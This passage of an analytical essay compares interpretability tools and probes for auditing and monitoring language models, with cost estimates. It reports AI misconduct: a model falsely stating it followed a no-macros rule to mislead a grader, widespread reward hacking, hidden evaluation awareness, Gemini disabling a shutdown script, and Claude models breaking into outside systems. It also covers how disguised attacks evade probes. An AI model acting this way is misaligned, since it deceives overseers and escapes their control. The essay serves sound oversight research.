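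The model's suspicion was visible without access to its activations. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently of Anthropic, said it could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low deception rates (Fortune, 2025). White-box tools added an estimate of how the model might act if it were less suspicious. The SAE was only partly responsible for this estimate, because a contrast between fictional and real scenarios needed no dictionary and had some of the broadest effects. The SAE's main contribution was to identify a latent that nobody had specified in advance.

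### An unexplained switch into Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Before the model's release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with an NLA, which turns activations into text. In one transcript, an English-speaking user in distress mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

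The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language. References to the language the model switched to appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was not English. This suggested that someone had translated prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. The researchers then found such data.

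This is the best-supported discovery in the audit, because anyone with access to the training data can inspect it without trusting the NLA. Retraining without the faulty examples would test whether they caused the switch. But a simpler tool, a standard language detector, might also have found them by flagging every training example whose prompt and response were in different languages. An investigator would have had to think of running it, though the symptom was a fairly strong hint.

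Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine what question would have led a supervised tool to the same observation. This is a fair point about how early the model represented Russian, but it is less convincing about finding the faulty data, because the language check doesn't require a question about the model's activations.

### Wrong answers from a tool, and a false label

In another case, automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Judging from the output alone, the model may have been trying to hide something, or it may have failed to use the tool's result.

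The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the causal effects of SAE latents, also showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's result. Evidence from this second method supports the account of how the model reached 491 better than it supports the claim about intent.

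A black-box test could check part of this explanation. If the model relies on an answer it has already worked out, it should accept the tool's output more often when the sum is too hard to do without the tool. The test would need only a few more prompts, but it would provide little evidence about whether the model noticed the discrepancy.

The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying example. Despite instructions not to use macros in a script, the model used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The NLA output described the model as thinking about how to mislead a grader. A code reviewer could have caught the broken rule and the false statement by reading the script. The NLA output also suggested a possible motive, which is useful for deciding how seriously to take the incident but much harder to verify.

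### Measuring unspoken suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without saying so. For each transcript, they chose 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and generated a description of the activation at each. They counted Opus 4.6 as aware of the test if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's judgments 97% of the time.

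By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the work, gives awareness rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% on real traffic from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their conversations.

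The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from coding work inside Anthropic, both of which were about designing evaluations. The researchers used that 4% as a rough noise level, but with so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up because the method checks 50 tokens per transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware.

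Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when they did things that should change the belief. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away from thinking so. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had made in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, though some of the changes were within the noise.

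These checks are better evidence for comparisons between evaluations than for any single percentage. On a blackmail test, the model's written output mentioned suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The sampled tokens were a small part of long responses, which may explain some of the misses, but the NLA also missed the suspicion at tokens right next to the remark. This is one of the few cases where the researchers could see that the tool had missed something, because the suspicion was stated in the output.

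A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this option but prefer the NLA, because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript and depends on the model answering honestly. Both concerns are reasonable, and running the two methods on the same transcripts would show how often they matter.

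### Probes that watch Gemini's inputs

A monitor for a deployed model usually targets a concept the developer has already named. Kramár and colleagues built supervised probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini products.

Their hardest practical problem was long inputs. They hid harmful requests in prompts padded with computer code, while the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Instead of averaging over the whole prompt, the version that the researchers selected scores every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. For one of its ten components, the score is

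$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score at token $j$ and $a_j$ is the learned weight on that token.

The table gives error rates in percent on test prompts. For the disguised attacks, a language model rewrote each harmful request as part of a story.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
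|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Attention-pooled probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

The selected probe fixed most of the problem with long inputs, even though it wasn't trained on any. Training an attention-pooled probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Using only the highest token scores can cause the opposite problem, false alarms. One such probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, probably because a million tokens offer many chances for a single high score.

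Disguised attacks remained a serious weakness for the selected probe, which missed twice as many of them as the prompted model did. On a separate set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4%, compared with 8.7% for the prompted model. The researchers chose this version of the probe after looking at test results, so its scores may slightly overstate its performance.

The probe's main attraction is that it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. The researchers got the lowest overall error by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a Gemini 2.5 Flash monitor. The margins of error were wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

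This comparison is better than those in most discovery cases because it tests the tool and the obvious alternative on the same labelled prompts. Security experts labelled many of the attacks, so the error rates are measured against a reasonable ground truth. However, these rates apply only to the test prompts and don't count attackers whom the deployed probe misses.

### Probes for reward hacking

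Some AI agents exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting this in the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three common agent benchmarks.

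The company found its signal by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic coding examples. To check what the signal represented, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This suggests that the signal represents something broader than the code in the synthetic examples.

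Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. The extra detections are hard to evaluate without the probes' false alarm rate. When at least half of all runs contain reward hacking, a detector that flagged every run would catch every case and still be right at least half the time. A customer would need to know how many honest runs the probes flag and how the cases the language models missed were confirmed.

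Goodfire's definition includes reasoning about hidden tests, copying a remembered solution and recognising an evaluation. A probe could find many of these without being good at detecting an agent that tampers with its own grader, which an overseer would probably consider more urgent.

### When written reasoning becomes less useful

The easiest way to monitor a reasoning model is to read what it writes before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic expects this to become less reliable because, as models improve, they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

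This strengthens the case for reading activations, but a weaker baseline doesn't make the white-box tools more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, after finding it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. The company runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which seems right given how often NLAs invent details. A monitor that acted on every alarming description could stop harmless work, and an agent could still be unsafe when the description was reassuring.

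Anthropic has also used SAEs to search training transcripts. *Section 4b*, a digest of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a pipeline that tracked latents for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. The pipeline flagged transcripts in which a latent's activity reached the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. This is a sensible way to choose what to read first, but the number of flags doesn't measure how much misbehaviour there is, because a percentile threshold flags a similar share of transcripts whether misbehaviour is common or rare.

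Investigators are starting to use the same tools on real incidents. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Whether a model believed it was still in a simulation affects how an investigator should judge its actions. Its activations can provide evidence of what it believed, but nobody can check that belief directly. Anthropic arranged for the research group METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

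### Misses and the missing comparison

Developers tend to publish the investigations that produced an explanation. If an NLA helped explain four strange behaviours, readers need to know whether the team tried it on five or 40. Even a complete list of attempts would leave out problems that nobody noticed. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

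A developer can roughly bound how many problems a monitor misses by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If they read 300 and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a problem they would recognise. In a million unflagged transcripts, nearly 10,000 could still contain one. This check also misses problems that readers can't see in the text, which are the ones a white-box monitor should be most useful for catching.

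Developers can only learn what investigators would have found without the tool by running a comparison during the audit itself. They could run the kind of randomised trial that would suit human auditing games, using strange behaviours as they arise instead of planted ones. The same investigators could take part repeatedly, because each behaviour would be new to them. The switch into Russian would have suited such a trial, because finding the mismatched training examples provided a clear way to judge whether an explanation was correct.

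## When discovery is worth its cost

A randomised trial would show how much an unsupervised tool adds to an audit, but an overseer also has to decide whether it adds enough to justify the time and computing it requires, including for fitting and running the tool, labelling and reading its output, and following up false leads.

### Running costs

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and activations of 8,192 numbers, like Llama 3.3 70B. It uses each parameter roughly once per token, so processing a token takes about 70 billion multiplications. A linear probe multiplies each number in one activation by a weight, which takes 8,192 multiplications. An SAE encoder with 65,536 latents does the same for every latent:

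$$8{,}192 \times 65{,}536 \approx 537 \text{ million}.$$

A tool that describes activations in text takes far more compute. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, so generating each token of a description takes about one forward pass of a model that size. The table assumes descriptions of 200 tokens.

| Tool | Multiplications per token examined | Compared with the model's own pass |
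|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,192 | About one part in 8.5 million |
| SAE encoder | 537 million | 0.8% |
| Second model of the same size reading the text | 70 billion | 1 pass |
| NLA description | 14 trillion | 200 passes |

These figures are for one layer. Running a similar SAE on all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B would add about 61% to the model's compute. But an overseer who has already found a useful latent can calculate that latent alone, which takes the same compute as a probe. This works for SAEs that give each latent a fixed threshold, but not for TopK SAEs, which have to compare all the latents to decide which ones to keep.

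Describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation with an NLA would take 200,000 passes. Researchers using an NLA to measure Claude's unspoken suspicion of tests sampled 50 tokens per transcript, which would take 10,000 passes for descriptions of the same length. A developer could do that for an audit of a few thousand transcripts, but hardly for every conversation with a popular assistant.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests layering monitors to handle such differences. Probes check everything, since they reuse numbers the model has already computed. An investigator agent with more expensive tools then examines the few cases that earlier layers flag, which should still cost less than having a person examine them.

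### Fitting a tool and reading its output

Training a large set of SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that training the Gemma Scope collection of more than 400 SAEs took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Training a single SAE takes much less compute. Suppose a developer trains one on 8 billion tokens, close to the amount of chat text in OpenAI's monitoring study. Running the 70-billion-parameter model over that text takes as much compute as processing eight million 1,000-token conversations. Training the SAE adds about 5%. An overseer who can download a suitable SAE avoids both steps. NLA training takes more compute, because each practice description requires about 200 passes to write and another 200 to turn back into an activation, before either model is trained on it.

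Labelling the dictionary takes comparatively little compute. If a language model reads 40 excerpts of 50 tokens for each of the 65,536 latents, it reads about 131 million tokens, less than 2% of the text used to train the SAE.

Reading the SAE's output can take much more compute than producing it. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues collected the 50 most active latents at every token of 50 general prompts. If each prompt had 100 tokens, this would produce 250,000 labels, or 2.5 million tokens at ten tokens per label. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 65,000 times as much compute to read those labels as the SAE needed to find the latents. The filters they used to shorten this output also took staff time to develop, because they required repeated tests.

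False leads also use up an investigator's time. Half of the AuditBench agents that read summaries from Petri, the automated auditor, used questions to pursue ideas from those summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Agents with only chat almost never raised that idea. On the models that were easiest to audit, agents with Petri scored five points lower than agents with only chat. Petri is a black-box tool, so SAEs are not the only tools that produce false leads. If a search gives a human team 100 suspicions, only five of them are real, and each takes two hours to check, the team spends 190 hours on false leads.

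### A rule for deciding when to search

An overseer can compare these costs with the expected benefit. Searching for unknown features is worthwhile when

$$p \times \Delta \times H > C.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model has a serious flaw that nobody has thought to list, and $\Delta$ is how much the search raises the chance of finding it, compared with the best cheap alternative. $H$ is the harm that finding the flaw would avoid, and $C$ is the extra cost of the search, including false leads. If 20 audits use the same SAE, each audit's share of the cost of fitting it is one twentieth.

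Suppose $p$ is 5%, $H$ is $30 million and the search costs an extra $100,000. Then $\Delta$ must be at least 6.7 percentage points. Nobody can know $p$ or $H$ precisely, but the rule still shows which estimates matter. If $\Delta$ is zero or negative, no amount of potential harm can justify the search, because the money would do more good spent on the alternative.

AuditBench's model that is sceptical of AI regulation shows how much the choice of alternative matters. The agent found this scepticism in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE.

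| Alternative to the SAE | Successes in 16 runs | SAE's gain | Value of the gain, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 | +44 points | +$656,000 |
| Activation oracle | 14 | −38 points | −$563,000 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 | −44 points | −$656,000 |

The SAE looks worth using when compared with chat, but it does worse than scaffolded prefilling by exactly the amount it beats chat. Differences this large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so the reversal is probably real for this model. But an overseer needs to know the average gain over many possible flaws, and the SAE added little even to chat across the whole benchmark.

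An overseer could also use both tools. If their failures were independent, adding the SAE to scaffolded prefilling would raise the success rate from 15 in 16 to 31 in 32. In this example, that gain of about three percentage points is worth roughly $47,000, less than half the cost of the search. The gain would be smaller if both tools tended to fail on the same runs. AuditBench tested each tool separately, so it can't show which combinations work best.

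The rule favours searching after a model has behaved strangely. When Claude Opus 4.6 began answering English prompts in Russian, its developers knew it had an unexplained flaw, so $p$ was close to 1. They also had a handful of transcripts to examine instead of millions. But a symptom helps the alternatives too, because it suggests simple checks, such as running a language detector over the training data.

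### Training a probe on a handful of examples

A successful search gives an overseer a name for the problem and a few confirmed examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim found with spam emails that a few examples can help a lot if the overseer also has plenty of harmless ones. They also tested probes on honesty, using Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the MASK benchmark.

For probes trained on one to ten dishonest answers, using 340 honest answers instead of only as many as the dishonest ones raised the AUROC of the five best by an average of 0.055 and their recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.034. For spam, recall rose by 0.093. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUROC, so they help most when examples of the problem are scarce.

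A language model can also write extra positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the real messages. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real examples. The probes seem to have started to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

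These results make supervision easier once someone has named a concept, but they don't solve the main problem with deception probes, which is that the probes often fail on new kinds of lies. The researchers trained and tested the honesty probes on the same benchmark. When they tested their spam probes on text messages, the extra legitimate emails slightly lowered recall. They also removed examples where the model didn't seem to know the right answer, which takes more work for a subtle flaw than for spam.

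Probes that can be trained on few examples leave less reason to keep an SAE running as a monitor after the search is over. But they also make each discovery more valuable, because an overseer who finds three real examples of a flaw may not have to collect hundreds more before starting to watch for it.

### Practical tests and basic research

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a programme for this kind of practical work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A researcher starts with a safety goal for future models, then chooses a "proxy task" on today's models that would show progress towards it. The task measures whether the researcher can do something with the tool, such as extract a hidden goal, which a proxy score like reconstruction error does not measure.

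The team recommends trying prompts, probes, steering and the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated. It also sets time limits and aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the programme. The team spent much of 2024 on SAE research, mostly improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and says it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. It learned more from practical tests such as the harmful-intent probes. It still considers SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but recommends building a dataset once the target is clear.

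One of the team's own investigations shows why it tries simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, it always complied. They reached this explanation and tested it successfully without looking at any activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

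Defenders of basic research object that useful science often begins without an application in mind. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before working them out. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares AI without deep theories to epidemiology without genetics. On this view, a poor result on a current task is weak evidence of what an early tool could become.

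*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives a more specific reason to want full understanding. A developer who suppresses a bad behaviour without knowing its cause doesn't know when it will return, just as someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. The post also argues that ambitious research has a good test of progress, which is whether researchers are finding simpler circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation) that still match what the model does.

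Another objection is that practical comparisons select the wrong tools. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that interpretability tools have overheads that black-box tools don't, so comparing tools by results favours those that beat the baseline over those that improve understanding. It argues that NLAs fail on both counts, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

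The DeepMind team's best reply is that researchers who follow their curiosity need a way to check whether they are making progress. The team accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But it thinks researchers are already drawn to this work more than its value justifies, and it describes the two-week limit as a point to review progress and decide whether to continue. Practical tests can also come after exploration. The team notes that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic explores freely and uses practical tasks mainly to confirm what it has found.

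The two sides are partly answering different questions. An overseer choosing a tool for next month's audit should count all of its costs. A research funder is betting that $\Delta$ will grow, so its current value matters less than whether it is likely to improve and how many later audits would benefit. The defenders' arguments support funding theory in general, but not any particular theory. SAE research measured its progress by reconstruction, which kept improving while the practical value of SAEs remained unclear. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's recent shift towards nearer-term safety work still leaves room for some basic research.

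### Reading neurons without a dictionary

The case for SAEs depends on the idea that single neurons are too tangled to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged that idea. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which has published SAEs. The neurons are the hidden units in a model's feed-forward layers. They are already part of the model, so studying them doesn't require training a dictionary.

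InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no neurons in its last layer that researchers could interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggested that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, while 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

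Cammarata thinks many neurons look tangled because they come to detect related things during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier than distinguishing passages on similar subjects. *Language Model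 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently supports part of the case, finding that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%.

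Using neurons could remove the need to fit a dictionary but leave an overseer with much more to read. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has about 121 active latents per token at one layer, while 286,000 neurons across the largest Gemma model's layers is several thousand per layer. The comparison isn't exact, because the SAE doesn't have to meet the 2.9% limit. An investigator who wants only the neurons most relevant to one behaviour might avoid most of the extra reading.

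testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and other unusual text. It also suggests checking whether a neuron's description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Both would be good tests for an overseer, who worries most about situations unlike those used to write the descriptions.

The most practical evidence so far comes from Anthropic's fellows programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using their descriptions, the text that activates them and their effect on the output, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering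 with trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, helps explain why looking at a neuron's output matters. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the Gospel writer John. It adds the name "John" in both cases, which explains why it responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

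When a concept already has a name, collecting labels for it still seems worthwhile. Goodfire itself chose probes, which are trained on labels, to detect reward hacking. For open-ended searches, neurons offer an alternative to scaffolded prompts that doesn't require training an SAE. Before training a new SAE, an overseer should now also check how much it is likely to find that the model's own neurons do not.
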